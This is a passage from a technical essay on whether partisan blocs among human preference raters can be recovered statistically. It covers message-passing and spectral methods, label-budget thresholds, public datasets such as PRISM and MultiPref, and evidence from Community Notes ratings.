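Without the echo, h_i behaves like the true bloc times a constant plus fresh, normally distributed noise. Li and Wei (2023), in *A Non-Asymptotic Framework for Approximate Message Passing in Spiked Models*, prove that this description stays accurate for a number of rounds nearly proportional to n. A single number is then enough to track the whole algorithm. Define

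F(γ) = E[tanh(γ + √γ G)],

where G is a standard normal variable. After each round, the new value of Q is F(λ²Q). This formula is called state evolution. Q is also the squared correlation between the m_i and the true blocs, and a fraction Φ(−λ√Q) of raters end up in the wrong bloc.

| λ | Squared correlation, eigenvector | Squared correlation, AMP | Wrong bloc, eigenvector | Wrong bloc, AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
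| 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 37% | 37% |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 25% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 13% | 11% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.23% | 0.14% |

At λ = 2, AMP makes a third fewer mistakes than the eigenvector because tanh keeps each score between −1 and 1, the values that represent certainty. *Approximate message passing from random initialization with applications to Z_2 synchronization* (Li, Fan and Wei, 2023) explains that no method can do better in the limit of many raters.

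Near the threshold, the advantage disappears. For small Q, F(λ²Q) is about λ²Q − λ⁴Q², so a tiny squared correlation is multiplied by about λ² each round, as in power iteration, and shrinks to zero if λ is below 1. Because tanh is almost linear near 0, knowing that every x_i is +1 or −1 doesn't help while the estimates are close to 0.

For a label table, Schmidt and Zdeborová give a version of AMP with one number per rater and one per comparison. State evolution then has two parts:

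Q_raters = F(ε² r Q_comparisons) and Q_comparisons = F(ε² L Q_raters).

With as many comparisons as raters and λ = 2, these equations put 13% of raters in the wrong bloc, compared with 16% for the eigenvector.

Schmidt and Zdeborová also tested how sparse a table can be before AMP performs worse than belief propagation, using equal numbers of raters and comparisons. State evolution was accurate from about 30 to 50 labels per rater and per comparison, and the two algorithms gave similar results down to about 10. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have many labels per rater but only three to five per comparison, so this test doesn't show whether AMP suits them. Belief propagation is the safer choice for such tables, and it is practical because 40,000 labels require only 80,000 stored messages.

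AMP gives a probability for each rater separately, but some uncertain placements depend on each other. If two raters nearly always agree with each other and with nobody else, they probably belong to the same bloc, even if it is unclear which one. A developer can capture this dependence by drawing complete assignments at random, each with its correct probability given the data. *Efficient Posterior Sampling for Z_2 Synchronization* (Li, 2026) gives the first algorithm proved to do this accurately in polynomial time for every λ above 1. It guesses the blocs of a small random set of raters, fills in the others one at a time with AMP-like estimates, and then accepts or rejects the whole assignment so that the errors even out. The algorithm requires λ as an input, and its running time may increase sharply as λ approaches 1.

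### Random and spectral starts

AMP can't start with every m_i at 0, because they would all stay at 0. One solution is to start from the leading eigenvector, which already partly matches the blocs. Earlier researchers added a separate refinement stage after AMP to make their proofs work, but Li and Wei show that it isn't necessary.

Starting AMP from random values is simpler than starting from the eigenvector. With 10,000 raters, random values have a correlation of about 0.01 with the true blocs. At λ = 1.2, the correlation grows by about 20% per round and reaches 0.5 after roughly 21 rounds. Li and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed is at most proportional to log n / (λ − 1), and that AMP then does as well as it would from the eigenvector. In their simulations with 10,000 raters and λ of 1.15 and 1.2, the random start matched the eigenvector start after several tens of rounds.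 The random start is no slower overall, because finding the eigenvector also takes several tens of rounds of power iteration.

The simulations are more relevant to real rater pools than the proof. The theorem requires λ − 1 to be at least on the order of n^(−1/9) log n and at most 0.2. If the unspecified constant in the lower limit were 1, the pool would need more than 10²¹ raters to satisfy both limits.

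### When only a few raters carry the signal

So far every rater has belonged to a bloc. Schmidt and Zdeborová also consider crowds in which only a fraction f of workers carry any signal and the rest answer at random. They measure the noise by Δ, which in a label table is 1/(ε²L). When the informative workers are evenly divided between the two sides, AMP starts to find them once Δ falls below a critical level of

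f √(m/n).

Since m/n equals r/L, this means f ε² √(rL) > 1. If half the raters are careless, the others' ε² has to be twice as large.

When f is only a few percent, a "hard phase" appears just above this critical noise level. The labels contain enough information for an exhaustive search through all possible assignments to find the informative raters, but AMP does no better than chance. Identifying these few raters requires knowing which responses their blocs favour, which in turn requires knowing who they are. AMP would stay near the correct answer if it started there, but it can't reach that answer without prior information about it.

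Schmidt and Zdeborová detect this by running state evolution twice, once starting with no information about the true answer and once starting from the true answer. If the two runs give different results, they compare the free energy of each, because the lowest free energy corresponds to the best possible accuracy. When the pool has four raters for every comparison, the hard phase exists only if f is below about 4.8%. When it has four comparisons for every rater, the limit is about 7.7%. They saw the same behaviour in belief propagation on sparse tables with 10,000 workers, of whom 1% were informative.

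The problem has no hard phase when the two blocs include most of the raters, but it could have one when a small group of partisans is mixed in with raters who otherwise show no consistent division. The hard phase shrinks or disappears if one bloc is larger than the other, because the average label then gives some information about the larger bloc's preferences. That information is less reliable for preference labels, where a shared lean also affects the average.

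### What the algorithms need to know

Belief propagation needs a value for ε, and with a wrong one it can miss real blocs or report false ones. Suppose (r − 1)(L − 1) is 400 and the true ε² is 0.1, so that λ is 2. If the developer assumes ε² = 0.02, each round multiplies the signal by 0.02 × 0.1 × 400 = 0.8, and the messages shrink towards zero as if there were no blocs. If there are no blocs but the developer assumes ε² = 0.1, each round doubles the noise until tanh limits it, and the algorithm sorts raters into two meaningless groups with high confidence. Running the algorithm on shuffled labels too would expose this second mistake.

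The two spectral matrices don't need ε. For a label table, dividing the position of the non-backtracking outlier by √((r − 1)(L − 1)) gives an estimate of ε. The version of AMP that Li and colleagues study doesn't need λ to sort raters, because it estimates the signal strength from the size of the current scores, but it still assumes equal blocs and noise of a known size.

Several papers calculate how wrong assumptions affect the error in related matrix problems. *Mismatched Estimation of rank-one symmetric matrices under Gaussian noise* (2021) covers a statistician who assumes the wrong signal strength but correctly assumes that the noise is independent and normally distributed. *The price of ignorance* (2022) gives an exact formula for the error when the statistician is also wrong about the structure of the noise. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023) do the same for rectangular matrices in *Mismatched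 estimation of non-symmetric rank-one matrices corrupted by structured noise*. They find that AMP and the Bayesian estimator, which should agree if the assumed model is correct, differ because the size of the signal is misjudged. An error in size alone wouldn't put any rater in the wrong bloc, because the bloc depends only on the sign of the estimate. But AMP's correction term is also calculated for independent noise, so it no longer cancels the feedback from earlier estimates if the noise has a different structure.

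A model can also fail because it describes people too simply. Schmidt and Zdeborová tried AMP and belief propagation on the bluebird dataset, in which every worker answered every question. With one accuracy per worker, both algorithms did badly compared with a majority vote. Stopping AMP after ten rounds helped. Giving each worker two accuracies, one for questions whose true answer was yes and one for those whose true answer was no, helped considerably, and both algorithms then matched a much more elaborate method. They concluded that an accurate model of the data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

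## When a partisan split can be recovered: how many labels it takes

A developer can estimate before collecting any labels whether two blocs would show up in them. In the simplest case, where every comparison divides the blocs equally, belief propagation starts to work when ε²√((r − 1)(L − 1)) exceeds 1. Replacing ε² with B, the average of b_k² over all comparisons, gives the signal strength for the general case:

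λ = B √((r − 1)(L − 1)).

Here r is the number of labels per rater and L is the number of labels per comparison. Each of a rater's comparisons links that rater to L − 1 other people, and each of those people has r − 1 further labels that help identify their group. The product (r − 1)(L − 1) therefore measures how much evidence from other raters reaches a rater in one round. The square root appears because the noise in these readings partly cancels. B measures how informative each reading is.

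Partisan raters don't disagree about everything. Suppose that a share f of comparisons is contested. On these, one bloc chooses the first response with probability (1 + β)/2 and the other with probability (1 − β)/2, so β is the gap between the two. On all other comparisons the blocs choose alike. Then b_k² is β² on contested comparisons and 0 elsewhere, which gives

B = f β².

Halving the contested share halves λ, but halving the gap cuts λ to a quarter. Making up for the smaller gap takes about 16 times as many labels per rater.

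### Six designs

With β = 0.5, 75% of one bloc and 25% of the other choose the first response on a contested comparison. Real raters may not be this far apart.

| Design | Labels per rater | Labels per comparison | Contested share | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 3 | 20% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| Keep only the contested labels | 10 | 3 | 100% | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Make all 50 labels contested | 50 | 3 | 100% | 0.5 | 2.47 |
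| More raters on each comparison | 50 | 10 | 20% | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| One rater on each comparison | 50 | 1 | 20% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 raters all label 1,000 comparisons | 1,000 | 100 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.63 |

In the first design, 300 people produce 15,000 labels on 5,000 comparisons. The split cannot be recovered, even though the blocs differ sharply on a fifth of the material. With three labels per comparison, each person would have to label more than 200 comparisons to bring λ above 1. Putting ten raters on each comparison also brings λ above 1, using the same 15,000 labels on 1,500 comparisons. With one rater per comparison, λ would be 0 even with 15 million labels, because no two raters judge the same comparison.

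The same 300 people could all label the same 50 comparisons, which would raise λ to 6. A reward model needs more variety, so a compromise is to give everyone 20 shared comparisons and 30 that nobody else sees. The shared part uses 6,000 labels and gives a λ of 3.8 by itself.

Even a method with a high λ can put individual raters in the wrong bloc. Of the 20 shared comparisons, only about four would be contested, and a rater goes against their own bloc on a quarter of those. Even someone who knew which four they were, and which response each bloc favours, would misplace 16% of raters. With ten contested labels per rater, they would misplace 5%.

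The formula assumes that tasks are assigned to raters at random. Karger and colleagues give every worker r slots and every task L slots, then pair the slots at random. This produces an average of (r − 1)(L − 1)/2 repeats, where a worker receives the same task twice, whatever the size of the pool. The first design would therefore have about 49 repeats among its 15,000 labels. Karger and colleagues warn that a worker can also start again under a new account. If every rater with 50 labels appeared as two raters with 25, λ would fall by 30%.

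Uneven workloads also change the calculation. Busy raters connect more people, so the average of r must be weighted by each rater's number of labels. If half the raters give 20 labels and half give 80, the weighted average is 68 instead of 50, and λ rises by 17%. The gain requires a method that can handle busy raters, such as belief propagation.

### Why fewer labels can be better

In the first design, dropping the 40 uncontested labels per rater, four fifths of the total, more than doubles λ. These labels contain no information about blocs, but the method still adds up the chance agreements and disagreements they produce. Without them, B rises from 0.05 to 0.25. The number of labels per rater falls by a factor of five, but λ grows only with the square root of that number.

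The same step makes the split recoverable in the last design in the table. With β = 0.1, members of a bloc choose their side's response only 55% of the time, and 100,000 labels are not enough to recover the split when all comparisons are used. Restricting the analysis to the 200 contested comparisons raises λ from 0.63 to 1.40. Without that restriction, each of the 100 raters would need to label about 2,530 comparisons to reach the threshold.

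In practice, nobody knows exactly which comparisons are contested. Suppose a filter keeps a share k of all comparisons and a share h of the contested ones. It multiplies B by h/k and the number of labels per rater by k, so it multiplies λ by roughly

h / √k.

A filter that keeps 30% of all comparisons and 80% of the contested ones raises λ by 46%. A filter that keeps 50% of all comparisons and 60% of the contested ones lowers λ by 15%, even though it keeps more contested comparisons than a random filter of the same size would.

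Filtering prompts by disagreement works poorly, because two equal, opposed blocs produce the same mix of votes as raters who are all undecided. The filter has to use other information, such as the prompt's topic. If raters keep the same identifier between rounds, a developer could also run a first round, find which kinds of prompt the leading eigenvector depends on, and ask more of those in a second round.

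The figure of 0.49 assumes that raters are equally likely to choose either response in every uncontested comparison. If 90% of raters instead choose the better response in each, and a pooled reward model predicts this accurately, subtracting the shared lean removes most of the noise and λ rises to about 0.9.

If very few comparisons are contested, message passing can also enter the hard phase that Schmidt and Zdeborová found in crowds with few informative workers, because the mathematics stays the same if raters and comparisons swap places. By their figures, this requires a contested share below roughly 5% to 8%, depending on the shape of the table. A contested share of one fifth is well above that range, but politics could easily make up less than 5% of ordinary chatbot prompts.

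### Small blocs and raters without a bloc

So far the two blocs have been equal. Suppose instead that a share p of raters belongs to the minority. Subtracting each comparison's mean label leaves an expected value of 2p b_k for the majority and −2(1 − p) b_k for the minority. The average square of the two factors, weighted by bloc size, is

(1 − p)(2p)² + p(2(1 − p))² = 4p(1 − p).

This factor scales λ according to the minority's size. It is 0.84 when the minority makes up 30% of raters and 0.36 when it makes up 10%. With a 10% minority, λ falls from 2.47 to 0.89 even in the design with 50 contested labels per rater. Restoring the original λ would take almost eight times as many labels per rater.

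The factor 4p(1 − p) is also the variance of x_i across raters, so we can include people who belong to neither bloc by setting their x_i to 0. For example, among the raters recruited in Italy for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), about 27% described themselves as left-leaning and 9% as right-leaning. The rest were centrists, declined to answer or did not think of themselves in these terms. If left and right were the two blocs and everyone else belonged to neither, the variance would be 0.33, and a partisan split would produce a third of the λ that two equal blocs would.

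### What public datasets could reveal

Few public datasets have enough overlap between raters. The table gives the λ for each, assuming two equal blocs, a fifth of comparisons contested and β = 0.5, which makes B = 0.05.

| Dataset | Raters | Labels per rater | Labels per comparison | λ if B = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | about 1,470 (mean) | 1 | 0 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 19 (median) | 1 | 0 |
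| HelpSteer2 | about 1,000 | 75 (mean) | 3 to 5 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| MultiPref | 189 | 225 (mean) | 4 | 1.3 |
| Community Alignment, shared prompts | 3,603 | roughly 7 to 26 | roughly 10 to 36 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Five-country survey | 15,000 | 20 | 5,000 | 15 |

HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of labels on helpfulness and harmlessness, has by far the most labels per rater, but only one person judged each prompt. The public version also does not record who gave which label, so no method could recover blocs from it. PRISM does identify its raters. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked raters to write their own prompts and to spend two of their six conversations on topics that people in their community, culture or country would disagree about. PRISM therefore contains much contested material, but no two raters judged the same responses.

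MultiPref, with a λ of 1.3, is just above the threshold. If its raters were divided as strongly as the table assumes, the eigenvector formulas suggest that about a fifth of them would still be assigned to the wrong bloc. With 189 raters, this λ is also not far above the range in which chance blurs the transition.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues released the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons. Most are on prompts that the raters wrote themselves, but at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. These shared prompts therefore have at least 25,820 labels, or about 7 per rater on average. Only the first prompt of a conversation can be shared, and the median rater had 26 conversations. If the average rater gave 26 shared labels, each shared prompt would have about 36. λ depends on where the dataset falls between these two cases.

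Raters in Community Alignment also chose the best of four responses. A choice of A over B, C and D gives three signed labels, one for each rejected response. Two raters who choose the same response agree three times, and two who choose different responses disagree once, about the two responses they chose. If everybody chose at random, a quarter of rater pairs would choose the same response, and agreements minus disagreements would average 3 × 1/4 − 1 × 3/4 = 0, the right value for raters with no shared preferences. But the three labels come from a single decision, so counting them as independent would overstate the evidence.

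For a partisan split, the choice of prompts is a bigger obstacle. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a language model write the shared prompts and told it to avoid politics, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects. Raters could bring up politics in their own prompts, but those prompts were not shared between raters. The shared prompts are therefore better suited to finding differences in broad values or style.

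The survey in the last row comes from the same paper. Each of 15,000 people in five countries chose among four responses to each of 20 prompts, drawn at random from a fixed list of 60. This design is close to ideal for detecting blocs, because λ would exceed 1 even with B as low as 0.0033. Placing individuals would be much harder, because only about four of each person's 20 prompts would be contested. The strongest pattern might also be a difference between countries, since the data combine all five.

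DICES, another public dataset, has many raters per conversation, but as Zhang, Milli and colleagues point out, it covers safety evaluations, not general preferences. The same methods would work on "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts coded as +1 and −1, and any blocs would be groups that differ on what is unsafe. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues could be treated the same way, with acceptable responses coded as +1 and unacceptable ones as −1. With about 48 ratings per participant, B would have to exceed 0.10 to pass the threshold, and with only 20 participants the threshold would be far from sharp.

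### More contested comparisons from the same prompts

The contested share depends on the responses as well as the prompts. Two partisans may disagree about religion, but if both responses to a question about grief are secular, their labels won't reveal the disagreement. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 language models on everyday prompts and looked for responses expressing traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion and family. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four independently drawn responses contained a traditional one. This rose to 60% when they asked the model, in a single request, to write four responses representing diverse values.

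If only sets with a traditional response can divide traditional raters from secular ones, the contested share rises from at most 15% to at most 60%. With β = 0.5, 50 labels per rater and three per comparison, this would raise the upper limit on λ from 0.37 to 1.48. The change requires no additional labels, but it makes the division look larger than it would in ordinary use, where chatbots rarely offer such different answers.

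### Linking raters through responses they share

Two raters who never saw the same comparison may still have judged the same response. For example, if one chose A over B and the other chose A over C, both favoured A. This overlap can help group raters only if the same responses appear in more than one comparison.

Wu and colleagues developed a four-step clustering method for this situation. Their model has n raters, split equally into g types, who compare M items in pairs. Each type has its own item scores, drawn at random between 0 and some upper limit, and its members choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each rater labels a random share s of all M(M − 1)/2 pairs.

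1. Draw two random samples from the labels, each containing about half of them. One is for clustering the raters and the other for estimating their preferences, so that errors in the first task do not bias the second.
2. For every rater, count each item's wins minus its losses and divide by √M. This gives a list of M numbers, the net-win vector.
3. Arrange the net-win vectors in a table and keep only its g strongest patterns, which are the ones with the largest singular values. Then pick a rater at random and group them with everyone whose remaining numbers are close to theirs. Repeat this with the raters who are left until there are g clusters.
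4. Fit a separate Bradley-Terry model to each cluster.

Net wins work well because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, M item scores determine a rater's expected labels for all M(M − 1)/2 pairs. When two items have similar scores, the expected label is about half the difference between them, so the expected labels depend almost linearly on the scores. Only differences between scores matter, so the signal lies in M − 1 directions, while the noise spreads over all the pairs. Counting net wins keeps those M − 1 directions and discards the rest, which leaves a fraction 2/M of the noise variance. With 1,200 items, the typical size of the noise falls by a factor of about 24.

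The approximation is only a little worse when preferences are strong. Wu and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which raters always choose the higher-scoring item. The angle between the list of expected labels and the directions that net wins preserve is then about 35 degrees, so net wins preserve two thirds of the list's squared length.

Their main theorem limits the number of mistakes. With high probability, each cluster differs from a true type by at most

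512 g max(M, n) log M log n / (s M²)

raters. The theorem requires the upper limit on the scores to lie between a small positive constant and 5, or else to be extremely large. At 5, raters choose the best item over the worst about 99.3% of the time. With as many items as raters, the share of mistakes in each type is at most 1/log n if each rater gives about 256 g² (log n)³ labels. This grows very slowly with the size of the pool, and no method could do with less than one label per rater.

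At realistic sizes, however, the guarantee is very weak. With 1,200 raters, 1,200 items and two types, it requires about 365,000 labels per rater, roughly half of all possible pairs of items, and still allows 14% of each type to be misclassified. With 120 raters and 120 items, it requires more labels per rater than there are pairs. The theorem shows how the method scales, but a developer cannot use it to plan a budget as they can with the formula for λ.

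A second theorem bounds the relative error in the preferences that the method estimates for each cluster. This error is at most a constant times either the error that would remain with perfect clusters or the share of raters in the wrong cluster, whichever is larger. A few misplaced raters therefore add limited error, although the constant grows quickly as preferences become stronger.

Wu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated raters. In the first experiment, with 1,200 raters and 1,200 items, they measured how many labels per rater it took to bring the average share of misplaced raters over 50 runs below 5%. They replaced the grouping rule in step 3 with k-means, a more robust standard clustering method. Their method needed the fewest labels, followed by k-means on the net-win vectors alone. Reducing the raw labels directly to their g strongest patterns did far worse, and k-means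 on the raw labels never came close to finding the types. The results were similar or better when the upper limit on the scores was 10, which the theorem does not cover.

The second experiment treated the number of types as unknown. It used 120 raters of 1, 2, 4 or 8 types and 120 items, and each rater labelled 5% of the pairs, or about 357. Assuming too few types gave large errors, because the method merged raters with different preferences. Assuming far too many also increased the error, because small clusters give noisy estimates. Wu and colleagues suggest increasing the number of types one at a time and choosing the one at which the estimated scores change least. But when there was only one type, assuming six barely increased the error. A developer could therefore divide a uniform population into six groups, obtain good predictions and wrongly conclude that the groups are real.

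Both experiments used data simulated from the model that the theorems assume, in which types have unrelated preferences. Human raters share many preferences, so their net-win vectors would be closer together than the simulated ones. With two blocs, one of the two strongest patterns would probably reflect the shared preferences, and only the other would separate the raters.

This can be tried on human data with PRISM by treating its 21 models as the items, since individual responses do not recur. In the opening turn of a conversation, a rater scored up to four models, which gives up to six pairs. Over 8,011 conversations, this gives at most 48,066 labels on 210 pairs of models, or about 229 labels per pair and 32 per rater. By the formula, B would have to exceed only about 0.012. This is optimistic, because six labels from four scores are not independent. This approach can also reveal only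 consistent preferences for one model's manner over another's. If the same model pleases one bloc on immigration and the other on religion, the two effects cancel. Even differences in taste for length would be muted, since Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to stay within 50 words.

### Linking raters through the text

A developer can also group comparisons with similar content. Kirk and colleagues used numerical representations of the text to sort PRISM's opening prompts by meaning, and assigned 70% of them to 22 topics. But knowing that two raters both asked about abortion does not show whether they chose alike. To tell, the developer has to order the responses consistently across comparisons, for example with the longer or the more religious one first, whereas the order makes no difference when raters judge the same comparison.

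Language models can do this ordering. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide which of two responses expressed more secular values. Its accuracy was 86% on 120 comparisons that they had labelled by hand, mostly from PRISM prompts with newly generated responses. For a second dimension, which contrasts self-expression with economic and physical security, its accuracy was 78%. If a share q of comparisons is in the right order, the bloc contrast is multiplied by 2q − 1 and B by the square of that. B therefore falls to roughly half its value at 86% accuracy and about a third at 78%. These figures are approximate because the accuracies include half credit for some errors involving ties.

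Once the responses are in order, raters can be grouped by how often each chooses the more secular response, even if they share no comparisons. Suppose every comparison is contested with β = 0.5 and the ordering is 86% accurate. The average labels of the two blocs are then about +0.36 and −0.36. With 19 labels per rater, the standard error of each rater's average is about 0.23, so a histogram of the rater averages would have two humps. If only a fifth of comparisons were contested, the bloc averages would be +0.07 and −0.07, and the humps would merge.

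PRISM's responses probably differ too little in values for this to work well. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the more traditional response in each PRISM conversation, then fine-tuned two Llama models on these choices. The fine-tuned models gave the more traditional answer in only 53% to 59% of comparisons with the original models, compared with 70% to 83% when the training responses were written to represent diverse values.

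Raters in PRISM also chose their own topics, so the two blocs may have asked different questions. If religious raters mostly asked about faith and secular raters mostly asked about science, a difference in how often they chose the secular response could come from the prompts. Comparing raters within topics reduces this problem but leaves fewer labels per rater. The method also finds divisions only along measured features, whereas shared comparisons can reveal unexpected splits.

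## Whether real raters form two camps

The calculations so far have put every rater in one of two blocs. Real raters might be spread along a continuous range of opinion, or disagree along several lines at once. The most evidence comes from Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, and it works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone.

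### The Community Notes formula

X codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts rater u's rating of note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is how helpful people find the note regardless of their views. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a common axis. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

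The sum μ + i_n corresponds to the shared lean a_k, and the product f_u f_n corresponds to x_i b_k. The main difference is that f_u can be any number, whereas x_i is +1 or −1. Leniency has no counterpart in the bloc model, because a rater who has to choose between two responses can't favour both. Goyal, Arora and Goel point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) that the sign of the axis is arbitrary, and the same is true of the bloc names.

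X fits the formula by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. According to Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, the penalty on the intercepts is five times the penalty on the positions. The fit therefore uses differences in viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as possible before it uses a note's general helpfulness.

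These are ratings of fact-checking notes, often on contested posts, rather than choices between AI responses. Raters also choose which notes to rate, which probably makes the split look stronger. The split can change once X displays a note. Chuai and colleagues found that people with views similar to the note author's then add more positive ratings, and people with opposing views add more negative ones.

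### One axis or two

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted this formula to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters. They also tried versions that give each rater and note a position on several axes, with one product per axis. To see how many axes the data support, they hid 2% of the ratings, fitted each version to the rest and measured its error on the hidden ones. X had meanwhile replaced the June 2026 file with a smaller one, so the full comparison uses 55.7 million ratings from July.

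| Number of axes | Typical error on hidden ratings | Strength of split (B) added by the last axis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.002 |

The last column converts the results to the scale of signed labels. The first axis lowers the average squared error from 0.142 to 0.095. Signed labels run from −1 to +1, twice the range of the ratings, so squared errors are four times as large and the drop of 0.047 becomes B = 0.19. This B is nearly four times the 0.05 assumed earlier for public preference datasets, and corresponds to a bloc contrast of about 0.43 on a typical note. On the June file, B is 0.22 for the first axis and 0.035 for the second. With about 199 ratings per rater and 91 per note, these values give λ of roughly 29 and 5, both far above the recovery threshold.

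Andreou and Sirivianos also fitted two axes after shuffling the ratings among all pairs of raters and notes. These axes did not improve predictions, yet each accounted for half of the fitted variation. In the real data, the shares were 57% and 43%. A large share is therefore no evidence that an axis is real. Better prediction of hidden ratings is much stronger evidence.

A bloc also has to persist across subjects. To test this, the researchers removed all notes on COVID and Ukraine, estimated raters' positions from eight other topics, and held those positions fixed. They then used half the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes and predicted the other half. For COVID, the error fell from 0.384 with no axes to 0.335 with one and 0.271 with two. For Ukraine, it fell from 0.383 to 0.352 and then 0.282. When they shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the second axis no longer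 helped. People's ratings of notes on guns or elections therefore help predict their ratings of notes on vaccines, and a single axis misses much of the connection.

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left against right, because notes on immigration, elections and climate divide raters strongly along it and notes about scams much less. They cite a separate study that matched X's own axis to an outside left-right scale. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest from its centre. This label is less certain because they had no direct measure of trust and because, in the test with removed topics, the second axis correlates equally weakly with both main axes. Part of the second axis may also reflect region or language.

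Goyal and colleagues argue for a single axis because a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of all notes, so extra axes may fit noise, and because one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But members of Congress vote with their parties, which can make their opinions look more one-dimensional than they are. Ordinary voters are less consistent. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that one axis explains 32% of the variation in Americans' answers to 46 policy questions. This is far more than the roughly 2% expected if the questions were unrelated, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. The hidden-ratings test directly checks whether extra axes fit noise. The second axis passes, and the third barely does.

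If there are two axes, the blocs that a two-bloc method finds will depend on which comparisons it uses. Notes on immigration, elections and guns divide raters almost entirely along the first axis. Notes on Ukraine divide them along a line at 43 degrees to that axis. If raters were spread evenly in all directions, switching from one set of notes to the other would move 24% of them to the opposite bloc.

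A one-axis model also misdescribes notes that divide people along a second axis. Among notes that have at least 100 ratings and barely divide raters politically, X publishes 71.5% of those that divide raters least on the second axis and 11.7% of those that divide them most. The one-axis fit describes the notes that divide them most as unhelpful and only weakly divisive, so it does not show that people at one end of the second axis like them. A two-axis fit gives these notes helpfulness scores that are just as low, so adding an axis would not get them published under X's present rule.

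### Two camps or a gradient

An axis shows that people differ, but they may still be spread evenly along it. Andreou and Sirivianos measured this with Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which for large samples is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

The bimodality coefficient is 1 if half of the raters are at one point and half at another, 0.56 if they are spread evenly over a range, and 0.33 if they follow a bell curve. Researchers usually take values above 0.555 as a sign of two camps.

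| Raters included | Number | Left-right axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.07 million | 0.378 | 0.198 |
| At least 20 ratings | 0.88 million | 0.488 | 0.260 |
| At least 50 ratings | 0.60 million | 0.597 | 0.360 |
| At least 100 ratings | 0.38 million | 0.641 | 0.384 |

Raters form two camps on the left-right axis only among people with at least 50 ratings. On the second axis they form a gradient at every level of activity. Andreou and Sirivianos attribute the lack of camps among less active raters to the penalty in the fit, which pulls people with few ratings towards zero and so fills the middle with raters we know little about. But people who rate hundreds of notes may also be more partisan than those who rate a dozen, which would fit the table too. The most active tenth of raters contribute 61.5% of all ratings, so they largely determine where the axes lie.

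The coefficient is a crude test. A lopsided distribution with a single peak can also reach 0.555. Two equal bell curves have separate peaks once their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, but the coefficient doesn't pass 0.555 until they are 3.7 apart. The conclusion here also rests on a plot of the raters with at least 50 ratings, which shows two clusters along the left-right axis. Hartigan's dip test is more direct because it measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single peak. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) applies it to the estimated political positions of accounts on the social network Gettr.

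Chuai and colleagues offer further evidence of camps. They fitted 200 axes to an earlier set of ratings and calculated the similarity of 78 million pairs of raters. The distribution of similarities had two peaks, which they take as a sign of distinct groups. Two peaks in the raters' own positions would be stronger evidence, because many similarity measures compare only the direction in which two people lean. Such measures count mild and extreme partisans on the same side as alike, so even a smooth gradient of opinion can produce two peaks.

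### What a two-bloc method does with a gradient

Suppose that raters' positions x_i follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The average agreement between two raters is still B x_i x_j, as it was for two camps. The eigenvector threshold calculation uses only the fact that the squares of the x_i average 1, so the outlier eigenvalue appears at the same λ and has the same value. A developer therefore can't use it to determine whether the raters form two camps.

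Dividing the raters at zero then produces two equal groups, with average positions of +0.8 and −0.8. The groups disagree systematically, and a developer who compared their average labels would find a split with 64% of the original B. But a third of all raters lie within 0.43 of the dividing line, where a little noise determines which group they are placed in.

Belief propagation can assign a rater to a bloc with high probability even when the rater belongs to neither. Suppose it assumes a bloc contrast of 0.3 and is given the response each bloc favours. A neutral rater labels 200 comparisons, choosing each bloc's favourite with equal probability. Each label moves the log-odds of belonging to bloc +1 up or down by 0.62. By chance, the total will be far enough from zero in about 72% of cases for the algorithm to place the rater in one of the blocs with at least 95% probability.

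The log-odds are more informative than the probabilities. A real bloc member with 200 labels would have log-odds of about +37 or −37, give or take 8. If many raters have log-odds much closer to zero than that, the two-bloc model does not describe them, even if most of their probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

With the eigenvector method, a developer can plot the scores and look for two peaks. If there are two equal blocs, the scores form two bell curves around +q and −q, each with variance 1 − q², where q² is the squared correlation between the scores and the blocs. Separate peaks appear only when q² exceeds one half, which requires λ > 1.41 if comparisons far outnumber raters and λ > 2 if there are as many comparisons as raters. Below these levels, a developer can still sort raters better than chance while the histogram has a single peak, so a single peak does not rule out camps. The scores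 from two blocs are still flatter in the middle than a bell curve, but at λ = 1.2 it takes nearly 3,000 raters to detect this reliably, and an even spread of opinion also looks flat.

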